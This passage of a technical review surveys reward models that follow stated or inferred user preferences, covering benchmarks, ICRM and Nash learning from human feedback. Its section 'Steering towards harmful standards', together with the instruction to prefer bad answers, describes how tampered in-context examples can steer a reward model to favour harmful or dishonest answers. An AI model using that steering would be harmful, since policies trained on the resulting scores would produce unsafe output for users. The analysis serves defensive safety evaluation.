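A more specific context makes judging easier but is harder to infer. In the extreme case, the context could be "The preferred response is P", which would make judging trivial, but finding the right context would be as hard as answering the original question. Pitis and colleagues suggested that annotators might spend their time better by writing down the context than by comparing more answers to ambiguous prompts.

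The bound applies to a model that averages utility over contexts, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't do. It also doesn't show whether a real classifier uses a context well when given one. To test that, Pitis and colleagues needed data in which the context determines the preference.

### A dataset of preference reversals

They started with about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts that had no single correct answer. For each, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two answers, so that a different answer was better under each criterion. Both answers had to be good, and both criteria had to be ones a reasonable person might use. GPT-4 Turbo then checked the results and rejected the poor ones.

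One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One of its two criteria favours verified nutritional and historical facts, and the other favours the economic effect on the food industry. A second version of the dataset replaces each criterion with a scenario. For this prompt, the writer is either a student in a nutrition class or a student preparing for a business competition. The scenarios are harder to use because the model has to work out which qualities matter.

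The instructions ruled out criteria about "level of detail" or "simplicity" and called for criteria that weren't direct opposites, so a contrast between a simple and a detailed explanation, like the one between P and T, would probably not have qualified. This made the dataset more varied, but it means the results don't directly measure how well models adjust the difficulty of an explanation.

The final dataset has 10,167 reversals for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common. The researchers judged 100 examples of each version without seeing the labels and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

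They tested reward models on both versions and on Multifaceted Bench, a separate dataset in which a system prompt provides the context:

| Model | Type | No context | Criterion | Scenario | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | Classifier | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM 7B | Classifier | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Mistral RM, fine-tuned on reversals | Classifier | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
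| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Generative | 49.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | Generative | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

The "no context" column refers to the version with criteria. Every model is near 50% there, as it should be on reversals.

UltraRM and Mistral RM had no special training on reversals, yet they got about 87% right when given a criterion, so part c was far from zero in both. Ordinary training lets a classifier ignore context but doesn't force it to. Many ordinary prompts contain instructions about style or content, and an answer that follows them is usually preferred, which may have taught the classifiers something about criteria. Their backbones had also learned a lot about language before reward training.

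Fine-tuning on reversals removed most of the remaining errors. It also raised accuracy on Multifaceted Bench by nearly 11 points, so the classifier had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset. A much smaller classifier, based on Gemma 2B, improved from 76.1% to 96.8% with criteria and from 65.5% to 90.9% with scenarios.

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is less informative, because the fine-tuned classifier was trained on thousands of examples from the same source as the test, while GPT-4 Turbo had to rate each answer from 1 to 10 without any reasoning. Ties between its ratings counted as random guesses. The results show that a classifier can learn to follow criteria very well, but they don't show that classifiers do this better than generative judges.

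### Why the reversals mattered

Pitis and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral RM on 40,000 examples from the Preference Collection, a dataset that provides a criterion with every pair. In its companion test set, the same answer generally wins with or without the criterion. Fine-tuning on the Preference Collection raised accuracy on the reversals with criteria from 86.7% to 90.8% but lowered it on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9% to 64.1%. Training on a smaller set of about 34,000 examples, which mixed reversals with UltraFeedback, gave 98.5% on the reversals and 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench.

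The first comparison favours the reversal data, because the test came from the same source. Multifaceted Bench is a fairer test, since neither training set included its data. On that benchmark, training on criteria without reversals made the classifier worse, while training on criteria with reversals made it better. This is good evidence that adding context to the training data isn't enough.

The same pair of answers doesn't need to appear with both labels. For each prompt, Pitis and colleagues randomly drew one of the two criteria for training, and separately one of the two scenarios. If the draws were independent, about half of the prompts had the same winner under both draws. But because the choice was random, nothing in the answers could predict the label across the dataset, so the network could lower its loss only through c, not b.

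### An instruction to prefer bad answers

A harder test pits the context against general quality. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and added one of two unusual criteria. One asked for nonsense and random ratings, so an obedient model should agree with the original votes about half the time. The other asked for bad examples and said to give poor responses higher ratings, so agreement should fall well below half:

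| Model | Agreement with no criterion | Criterion asks for nonsense | Criterion asks for bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Mistral RM 7B | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Mistral RM, fine-tuned on reversals | 77.2% | 53.5% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 72.7% | 54.3% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% |

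UltraRM's agreement fell from 77.1% to 71.9%, almost the same level as with the nonsense criterion. If it had reversed all its usual verdicts, agreement would have fallen to 22.9%. The criterion had some effect, but on most pairs it was too weak to overcome the classifier's general preference for good answers.

Generative models often failed too. Llama 3 8B Instruct was hardly better than UltraRM at preferring bad answers, and even GPT-4 Turbo was far from fully reversing its preferences. In this test, model size mattered at least as much as whether the model was a classifier.

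Fine-tuning on reversals brought the classifier's agreement down to about 52%. In the three-part score, c had become large enough to offset b on average but not to outweigh it. One likely reason is that both answers in every training reversal were good. The classifier had learned to choose between good answers by criterion, but it had never been trained on a pair in which the worse answer was the correct choice.

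### Profiles and demographic descriptions

A criterion applies to one prompt, but a developer might prefer to describe each user once. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write five user profiles and label the test pairs as each user would. When given the matching profile, the fine-tuned classifier agreed with 80.3% of these labels on average, up from 70.7% before fine-tuning.

They also had GPT-4 Turbo infer a profile from a user's choices, which the classifier then used. Average accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 69.6% from eight and 76.2% from 32. Like the latent-variable models for individual users, this method recovers missing context from past choices, but it produces text that a person can read and correct. GPT-4 Turbo also simulated the users by acting out profiles, so real people may be less consistent.

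Short demographic descriptions worked much less well in an independent test. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured how closely the scores of open reward models, including UltraRM, matched the answers of different groups in American opinion surveys. Elle then described the group in the prompt in one of three ways, such as telling the model to answer as a member of the group. The effect sizes were very small, between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the groups better with no description.

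The two studies are compatible. A criterion states the quality that should decide the preference, whereas with a demographic description the model has to infer what members of a group think about a particular question. The groups also overlap, so even a model with perfect information about their opinions would often need to change its scores only slightly. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may respond better. Still, the result suggests that a classifier that can use a criterion may not be able to use every relevant description.

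### Steering with examples

People sometimes find it easier to choose between answers than to state a criterion. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM), in which a classifier takes its standard from examples. The input contains several example prompts, each followed by a chosen and a rejected answer, and then the new prompt and one answer to score. Changing the examples steers the model without changing its weights.

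ICRM's head gives each answer two numbers, a utility u and an evidence score s. For answers A and B, the model computes

μ = σ(u_A − u_B) and τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1,

where softplus(t) = log(1 + e^t), which is always positive. The number μ is the predicted probability that A wins, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The number τ expresses how sure the model is of that probability.

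μ and τ define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Its two parameters, μτ and (1 − μ)τ, act roughly like counts of wins for A and for B. With μ = 0.8 and τ = 5, the distribution has a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. Raising τ to 50 leaves the mean unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to 6 points.

For a training pair in which A is the chosen answer, the loss is

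loss = −E[log p] + (λ/N) · KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1)).

Here p is the unknown probability that A wins, E is the average over the model's Beta distribution, and N is the number of examples in the input. The left-hand term falls as the model becomes more certain that A wins. The other term is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty for moving away from Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which weakens as N grows.

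The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on one pair keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. Hong and colleagues prove that their loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap, where the Beta distribution's parameters are 1 + N/λ and 1 for N examples. With λ = 0.1, the value they chose for their main tests, the predicted probability for the chosen answer that minimizes the loss is 91.7% with one example and 99.4% with 16. Starting with one imaginary win for each answer, then adding 10 wins for the chosen answer with one example or 160 with 16, gives the same probabilities.

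ICRM is a Bradley-Terry model in which the stated context is a set of examples. For any fixed set, each answer has one utility, and the differences between utilities determine the log-odds of μ. ICRM therefore obeys the triangle condition and can't represent the curious adult's cycle.

### How well the examples work

Hong and colleagues trained ICRM on public preference data with between 1 and 16 examples before each pair. They then tested it on RM-Bench, taking the examples from the same domain as the test pairs:

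| Domain | Static Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM | ICRM, 1 example | ICRM, 8 examples | ICRM, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 69.3 | 67.8 | 48.2 | 66.6 | 70.1 |
| Safety | 96.0 | 92.4 | 85.6 | 91.7 | 95.4 |
| Code | 53.2 | 53.1 | 50.2 | 53.7 | 55.4 |
| Maths | 62.1 | 57.5 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| Average | 70.2 | 67.7 | 60.5 | 67.6 | 70.8 |

ICRM improved by more than 10 points as the number of examples rose from 1 to 64, even though training used no more than 16. With one example, results depended heavily on which example was chosen, and the standard deviation between runs was 12.6 points on chat and 15.4 on safety. Average accuracy on chat with one example was slightly worse than guessing.

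With 64 examples, ICRM roughly matched the static Bradley-Terry model, which needed none. Qwen3 4B, a language model that Hong and colleagues prompted as a judge, scored 70.3. ICRM's advantage is therefore flexibility, not higher accuracy on ordinary preferences. That flexibility requires processing the examples again in every scoring run, and a long list may not fit in the model's input.

Static classifiers did worse with the same examples added to their input. The Bradley-Terry model fell from 70.2 with no examples to 67.8 with 64 examples, and another classifier, GRM, fell from 68.2 to 64.9. Their training included no lists of labelled examples, so the unfamiliar text may have distorted their scores.

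In the clearest test of steering, Hong and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in two benchmarks of helpfulness, honesty and safety, both in the examples and in the test pairs. ICRM matched the reversed labels more often as the number of examples rose, reaching up to 89% accuracy. They say that fixed classifiers can't adapt to this reversal, but they didn't test this. Pitis and colleagues' results suggest that the claim is too strong in general, since an ordinary classifier can reverse many preferences when the input states a criterion.

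### What makes ICRM use its examples

An ablation compared ICRM with a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data and the same examples. For each model, the researchers reversed between 0% and 100% of the examples in the input and measured how often its choices followed the reversed standard. If 30% of the examples were reversed, they wanted 30% of the choices to be reversed as well. The table gives the average distance from this target, so lower is better:

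| Training loss | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, with examples | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ICRM without the KL penalty | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ICRM with a constant penalty | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| ICRM with a penalty that weakens with N | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The plain Bradley-Terry model did hardly any better than a model that ignored the examples and was right half the time, which would score 0.27. More examples didn't help. ICRM had the same problem without the KL penalty, so the Beta distribution alone didn't cause the improvement.

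The plain model failed, as we would expect from the cancellation argument. Hong and colleagues assumed that the examples and the pair to be judged followed the same standard, and their training recipe includes no reversed labels, so part b could account for the labels without the examples. But ICRM with the penalty learned to use the examples from the same training data, so reversals in training aren't strictly necessary.

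The proof of a finite minimum doesn't explain this, because the best prediction for a pair depends on the number of examples but not on what they contain. The penalty may stop b from producing very large gaps, so that c can still outweigh it. A gentler loss might also preserve more of the backbone's existing ability, as a language model, to continue a pattern from examples. The ablation doesn't test either explanation. Adding reversed examples to the training of both models would show whether the plain Bradley-Terry loss can catch up.

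The target in this test is also debatable. If 30% of the examples are reversed, a model might reasonably give the ordinary answer a 70% chance of winning every comparison, and so choose it every time. A model that always followed the majority of its examples would score about 0.18, worse than ICRM with 16 or more examples. A low score therefore means that the share of reversed choices matches the share of reversed examples, which a developer may not always want.

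### Steering towards harmful standards

The 89% accuracy on reversed labels means that ICRM learned to score the more harmful or dishonest answer higher when its examples were labeled that way. A policy trained on those scores would learn to produce such answers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend restricting access to unsafe examples, monitoring for misuse, and keeping safety filters in place whatever standard the reward model has inferred.

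The same property makes UltraRM's failure to prefer bad answers on request look better, because a classifier that mostly ignores such requests is hard to misuse as well as hard to adapt. RewardAnything and other judges that accept any written principle raise the same concern as ICRM, but a reviewer can read the principle. With ICRM, the reviewer would have to notice a harmful pattern across dozens of example pairs.

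Tampering with a small share of the examples could also matter. On a separate set of moral dilemmas, when ICRM had 64 examples, the share of its choices that followed the reversed standard was on average within about 8 percentage points of the share of examples that were reversed. Someone who reversed a fifth of the examples might therefore change about a fifth of the verdicts, whereas a model that followed the majority would be unaffected.

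Developers can partly control this by choosing which reversals to train on. Pitis and colleagues' classifier followed criteria almost perfectly when both answers were good but didn't learn to prefer bad ones. A developer could extend this by adding pairs in which a harmful answer loses under every criterion, so that b strongly favours safety and c decides only between acceptable answers. Neither study tested whether a determined attempt could still steer such a model.

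## Which reward models follow a stated preference best in tests?

No type of reward model does best in every test. When the input states the one criterion that matters, a strong generative judge chooses correctly almost every time, and so does Pitis and colleagues' classifier trained on preference reversals. Accuracy falls to about 75% or lower when the model has to find the relevant facts in a long profile or infer a preference from a description of the user. In these harder tests, trained classifiers often match language models that judge without reward training. A pairwise judge trained on users' choices did better than both in the one test that compared all three.

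### One relevant fact or a whole profile

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can use a user's profile to pick which of two answers that user would prefer. Each profile contains about 200 statements of the user's values, taken from real responses to the World Values Survey, and four statements of style preferences, covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Combining 18 sets of values with 16 sets of style preferences gives 288 profiles.

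GPT-4o wrote two opposing answers to each of 24 prompts, such as whether family is important, and then rewrote them in different styles. The profile determines the correct choice, so the labels come from a rule rather than people's votes. People checked a core part of the data and found 98.6% of it valid.

With no profile, the best model was right 42% of the time. The full profile raised this to about 75%, and giving only the relevant statements raised it to over 99%. Providing values alone or style alone improved accuracy by about 12% across the six models. The figure of over 99% is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 was always right when it saw just the relevant statements. Still, the lower accuracy with the full profile shows that the models could apply a preference once someone had picked it out, but had trouble finding it among 200 others.

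In some pairs, the user's values and preferred style conflict. For example, if a user cares deeply about family and likes a warm tone, the choice might be between a cold answer that agrees with their view and a warm one that disagrees. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, all six models favoured style. On average, they chose it about two times in three, a gap of 33 percentage points. The classifier Skywork-Qwen-3-8B had the largest gap, at 47 points. The bias remained when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style, so the long list of values wasn't the cause.

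The scoring rule counts the answer with the right values as correct in these cases, although the profile doesn't rank values above style. Some of the lost accuracy therefore comes from reward models putting style ahead of values, when the researchers put values first. Accuracy was higher when the prompt stated the priority.

Stated values helped the four language-model judges more than stated style did, while the two classifiers did better on style. This is weak evidence about the reward model families, because both classifiers have 8 billion parameters and the judges include GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values, but did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.1 8B.

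*Personalized RewardBench* shows a similar gap between tests with a stated criterion and tests without one. It contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from real users, each of whom has a list of personal criteria. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer in each pair to meet the user's criteria and the other to avoid them. On those criteria, annotators rated the answers meant to meet them above 4.8 out of 5 and the others below 1.5. The difference in general quality was much smaller.

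The main comparison gave the models no information about the user. Averaged over three subject areas, Gemini 3 Flash scored 74.6%, InternLM2 7B (the best classifier) 70.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.5% and GPT-5.1 67.7%. These scores are well above 50% because many personal criteria are things most people want, such as practical advice.

When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This is close to a best case, since the same model had written the answers from the same criteria. No classifier received the true criteria, so the result doesn't show that generative judges use them better than classifiers do.

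### Requests that imply a style

In many conversations, users describe their situation and leave the assistant to infer what kind of answer would suit it. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a test built around such requests. For each of 1,097 prompts, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then read all four and wrote a separate request to suit each one.

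Two people ask the same question about armed robbery. One is preparing legal documents and needs a short, formal answer, while the other is planning a safety workshop for teenagers and needs a long, chatty one. Neither names a style, so the reward model has to infer it, as it would have to infer that a medical student wants the technical explanation of vaccines.

Each answer is right for exactly one of the four requests. A model that ranks the answers the same way for every request therefore gets 50% of pairs right and picks the best of the four answers 25% of the time. These baselines make the scores easier to interpret than those on RABench, where a judge can do fairly well without the principle.

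Each request also comes in three wordings. Zhou and Li measured stability as the share of cases in which a model ranked all four answers identically for all three:

| Model | How it judges | Pairs | Best of four | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | Classifier | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Probability of "YES" | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | Ranks all four together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
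| Qwen3 235B | Rates each from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Rates each from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The 8B classifier was as accurate as a language model about 30 times its size and far more stable. Zhou and Li conclude that scalar models, their term for classifiers, balance accuracy and stability better than generative ones. Seven of the eight classifiers had stability scores between 49% and 60%, while the 14 generative setups ranged from 0.2% to 60.4%.

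Stability has no value without accuracy, because a model that ignored the request completely would score 100%. It is also a strict measure, since swapping the two worst answers counts as a failure even though it makes no difference to a developer who keeps only the best one.

The set-up also favours the classifiers. They were trained on preference data, whereas the generative judges were ordinary language models with no training as judges. With the "YES" prompt, the judges had to decide whether an answer was relevant and factual, which helps little in choosing between correct answers that differ in style. Ratings from 1 to 10 often tie, and ties count as errors, which probably explains why Llama 3.1 8B got only 30% of pairs right.

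Answer order, rather than wording, may also explain much of the ranking method's low stability. The researchers shuffled the four answers at random before each ranking, so a judge sensitive to position could change its ranking when the order changed. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), which compares prompted judges, fine-tuned judges and classifiers on legal answers, reduces this problem by running every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

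The classifier RM-Mistral 7B got 50.0% of pairs and 25.2% of best-of-four choices right, almost exactly what guessing would give. This looks like a technical fault, because the same model was the most accurate classifier in a test of creative writing described below.

Picking the best of four answers is harder than judging a pair because the right answer has to beat three rivals. A model that judged each pair correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, would pick the right answer 34% of the time (0.7³). Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 49%, so its errors tend to fall on the same requests. A developer using it for best-of-N sampling would still get an answer meant for someone else about half the time.

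RMGAP covers only style. Language models wrote and checked nearly everything in it, and people inspected a fifth of the cases. It can't show whether a real person preparing legal documents would pick the answer labelled as preferred.

### Choices made by real users

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from people who wanted the answers for themselves. Its 800 pairs of answers come from the logs of a widely used Chinese AI assistant. In some pairs, the user chose between two answers, and in others the user asked for a new answer to replace the first. The pairs fall into four equal groups, according to whether the better answer recognised the user's current state, inferred an underlying need, matched a preferred style or respected a long-term preference.

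The researchers trained several reward models from Tencent's Hunyuan-3 language model. Two of them, a Bradley-Terry classifier and a pairwise generative judge, learned from pairs in which a regenerated answer counts as better than the original. The classifier scored 59.5% and the judge 76.9%.

This is one of the few comparisons that hold both the starting model and the training signal fixed, and the gap is large. But the judge both generates its verdict as text and reads the two answers together, and either difference could explain the gap. Reading them together could help if regenerated answers tend to differ from first attempts in some recognisable way, because a model that sees both could detect this more easily. Testing a pairwise preference model with a numerical output would have separated the two explanations. *RRC* also found that a generative model ranked answers much better than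 a classifier when both started from Llama 3.2 3B and were trained on the same data.

Hong, Lei and colleagues then tested 18 general language models as judges, with and without a short user profile. The profile gives the user's age group, life stage, region, schooling, type of device, use of AI and habits in rating answers. The table shows the trained judge and five of the others, with accuracy on all 800 pairs and on the 200 about style:

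| Judge | All, no profile | All, with profile | Style, no profile | Style, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained pairwise judge | 76.9% | 81.9% | 62.0% | 76.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65.3% | 66.9% | 58.0% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.3% | 65.9% | 59.0% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | 64.6% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 61.8% | 67.1% | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 62.3% | 50.0% | 58.5% |

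The best untrained judge was more than 11 points behind the trained one, and more reasoning didn't close the gap. Of four judges tested without a profile at both low and high thinking effort, three did worse at high effort. GPT-5.5, for example, fell from 63.8% to 58.6%.

The profile helped mainly with style, where all 19 judges improved, by 10.7 points on average. It made almost no difference to the other three groups. This is plausible, because a judge can infer something from a person's age and schooling about how they like an explanation written, but little about what they need at that moment.

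Ten annotators who did the same task agreed with the users' choices 82.7% of the time, and 80.7% on style. They apparently saw only the conversation and the answers, not a profile. Much of the information about style may therefore have been in the conversation, where the language models failed to use it. The checks on the data may also have favoured pairs on which annotators and users agreed.

A profile of this kind states facts about a person rather than a preference. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that adding demographic profiles had little average effect on language-model judges, much as Elle found with open reward models. The gains on style show that such facts can help when they are relevant to the choice.

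### Creative writing with no stated reader

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, the source of a much-quoted result in favour of generative models. The benchmark contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, across eight genres. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed those with factual errors, serious grammatical mistakes or large differences in length. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

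The headline figures are 52.7% for classifiers, 53.9% for language models judging without special training, and 81.8% for generative reward models that reason first. The 52.7% is an average over four classifiers in both languages, and the 53.9% covers 14 judges. But the 81.8% is the score of a single model in English:

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | Classifier | 62.6% | 55.6% |
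| Skywork-Reward 8B | Classifier | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | Classifier | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath 7B | Classifier | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-R1, from DeepSeek-Qwen 7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1, from DeepSeek-Qwen 14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, from Qwen2.5 7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The three generative models average 67% in English and 62% in Chinese, compared with 52% and 53% for the classifiers, but most of the lead comes from one model. In English, the other two RM-R1 models did no better than the best classifier. All three belong to the same series and reason before the verdict, so these shared traits can't fully explain why one scored 81.8%. Its starting model may be part of the reason.

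The classifiers' average is also doubtful. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so there is little reason to expect it to judge stories well. AceMath's English results match those of the 27B Skywork model exactly in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average, which is probably a copying error. Ying and colleagues describe the classifiers as statistically no better than chance, but RM-Mistral's 62.6% on 1,200 pairs is far above chance.

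Scores vary widely by genre. In English, the best RM-R1 model ranged from 65.5% on role-playing to 92.0% on poetry, and RM-Mistral from 44.8% on role-playing to 78.3% on scripts. Some of the largest differences are due to small samples. In Chinese poetry, AceMath scored 18.2% and the 27B Skywork model 81.8%. Nearly all the scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests it has about 11 pairs and the two models got two and nine right.

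Reasoning alone doesn't explain success here either. Among the 14 untrained judges, OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 48.1% in English and Claude 4 Opus with thinking scored 61.0%. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored highest, at 68.7%. ByteDance researchers also helped build the benchmark, and Doubao wrote some of the texts.

The benchmark's main limitation as a test of context dependence is that it doesn't specify a reader, so a model can do well just by learning its annotators' shared taste.

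### Naming criteria or setting their weights

None of these tests includes ArmoRM, so they provide little evidence about multi-head models. The closest evidence comes from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave generative judges a structure much like a multi-head model's. In that study, 21 language models compared about 50,000 pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail, and separately chose an overall winner.

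After the researchers excluded two judges with a strong position bias, judges who chose different winners still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. They disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more, although all 19 found the same plan more specific and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found the other plan more insightful.

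Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and learned a weight for each attribute from the labels of each of 17 datasets. Average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per dataset, learning the weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges tested, but fine-tuning did better for three of them when all the labels were used.

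With three of four judges, learned weights gave higher accuracy than a written rubric that named the same six attributes. With the fourth, they were 0.07 points behind. A rubric lists what to consider, but the judge must still decide what to do when the criteria conflict. A developer who writes "plain, but accurate and detailed" has not said how much detail to give up for plainness, so judges will make different trade-offs.

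The comparison slightly favours the weights, because the researchers fitted them to labels from the same datasets as the test. They used a single set of weights for all the prompts in each dataset, so the results show that weights can adapt a judge to a known standard, but not that they would change correctly from one reader to the next, as a gating network's weights should.

### Why the results disagree

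The tests differ in the context they give models. EVALUESTEER supplies a long list of preferences, RMGAP a situation, and *UXBench Pro* a few facts about the user, while WritingPreferenceBench supplies no context. A high score on one test need not carry over to another. An RM-R1 model led WritingPreferenceBench, 19 points ahead of the best classifier. What appears to be the same model averaged 67.4% on *Personalized RewardBench* without user information, slightly below several classifiers.

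How a model judges answers can matter more than which type of reward model it is. In RMGAP, Qwen2.5 7B got 43.8% of pairs right when it rated answers from 1 to 10, 58.2% when it ranked them and 66.8% when its score was the probability of "YES". This 23-point range is wider than the gap between the best classifier and the best generative model in RMGAP, *UXBench Pro* or WritingPreferenceBench.

A larger model does not always follow a stated preference much better. Qwen3 235B beat the 7B "YES" judge by only 3 points on RMGAP pairs. On *Personalized RewardBench*, the 20B version of the InternLM2 classifier scored 5 points lower on average than the 7B version. Size mattered more when Pitis and colleagues instructed models to prefer bad answers.

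Differences in training explain much of the remaining disagreement. RMGAP compared trained classifiers with untrained judges, and the classifiers did as well or better. *UXBench Pro* trained both kinds of model on the same signal, and the pairwise judge did clearly better. Pitis and colleagues tested a classifier trained on preference reversals, but neither of these studies did. A fair comparison would train a classifier, a multi-head model and a pairwise judge from the same language model on the same reversals, then test all three on choices made by people.

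## Does a more expressive reward model give a better policy?

A more expressive reward model does not reliably give a better policy. On some benchmarks, policies trained with GPM or HRC have beaten policies trained with a Bradley-Terry model. But the GPM policies also produced longer answers, and HRC's best results depended partly on a new training method. None of these experiments shows that a policy improved because its reward model could represent cycles.

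### What to aim for when no answer is best

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the answers with the highest score. The curious adult prefers M to P, P to T and T to M, so no such answer exists for them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes looking for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

They define a policy's win rate against a rival as the average probability that people prefer its answer to the rival's answer to the same prompt. If π is the policy and π′ the rival, the target is

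π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π preferred to π′).

A Nash equilibrium is a policy whose win rate against its strongest opponent is as high as possible. A policy always ties with a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above 50%. The minimax theorem from game theory ensures that some policy guarantees 50%.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses to paper, but one who chooses each move a third of the time wins half the games on average against any opponent, counting a tie as half a win. The adult's 80% cycle has the same solution, a policy that gives M, P and T a third of the time each. Against a rival that always gives T, this policy wins 20% of the time with M, 80% with P and 50% with T, which averages 50%.

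A small change in preferences can greatly change a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry score. Suppose the adult prefers M to P 81% of the time instead of 80%. M now has a slightly higher fitted score than P or T, so a policy that maximises only this score always gives M, even though the adult prefers T to M 80% of the time. The equilibrium hardly changes, giving T 34% of the time and M and P 33% each. Munos and colleagues describe a similar case with three groups of people and argue that the equilibrium reflects the population's diversity better.

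That argument depends on the preferences forming a cycle. If 60% of readers want P, 40% want T and the prompt doesn't name the reader, the equilibrium policy gives P to everyone. The equilibrium policy does avoid one problem with Bradley-Terry scores. In the earlier example, adding T2, a slightly worse copy of T, raised T's score above P's. The equilibrium policy still chooses P, because P beats each rival 60% of the time.

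Even when preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium may not help someone who sees only one answer. The adult would get M, P or T at random, and the preferences don't show that this is better for the adult than always getting M.

### Highest score or highest win rate?

Munos and colleagues also show that these two goals can conflict when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Their example has three answers with scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A policy that can choose freely should always give the third answer, which has both the highest score and the highest win rate.

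Suppose the policy can give the top answer only if it gives the worst one twice as often. A strong penalty for drifting from the starting model can have nearly this effect. The mixture's average score is 2.20 / 3, or 0.73, above the 0.69 from always giving the middle answer. But the middle answer beats the worst 67% of the time and the top one 18% of the time, so it beats the mixture 50.5% of the time.

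The goals differ because a large lead counts in full towards the average score, while a win rate can't exceed 100%. With scores of 0, 3 and 10, the mixture still has the higher average, at 3.33, but the middle answer beats it about 64% of the time. If the scores measure how much the answers are worth to people, the mixture is the better choice even though it loses more often.

### Training towards the equilibrium

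Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against an opponent that is a blend of the current policy and the starting model. Both answer the same prompt, and the policy's reward is the probability a preference model assigns to its answer being preferred over the opponent's, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

When preferences form a cycle, a policy that responds only to its current opponent can keep switching among the same answers. If the opponent mostly gives P, M earns the highest reward. Once M is common, T earns the most, and once T is common, P does again. Many algorithms guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, but developers normally release the latest policy. Munos and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, Nash-MD's latest policy approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

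Munos and colleagues tested their algorithm on text summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version, whose opponent in training was mostly the current policy, beat a policy trained with an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time. The version trained entirely against the current policy won 48.9% of the time, and the one trained entirely against the starting model won 14.8%. The choice of opponent therefore made more difference than the change from a reward model to a preference model. The researchers say the comparison with ordinary training isn't entirely fair, because the two kinds of model may differ in quality and because they didn't tune each method's settings.

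### Policies trained with GPM

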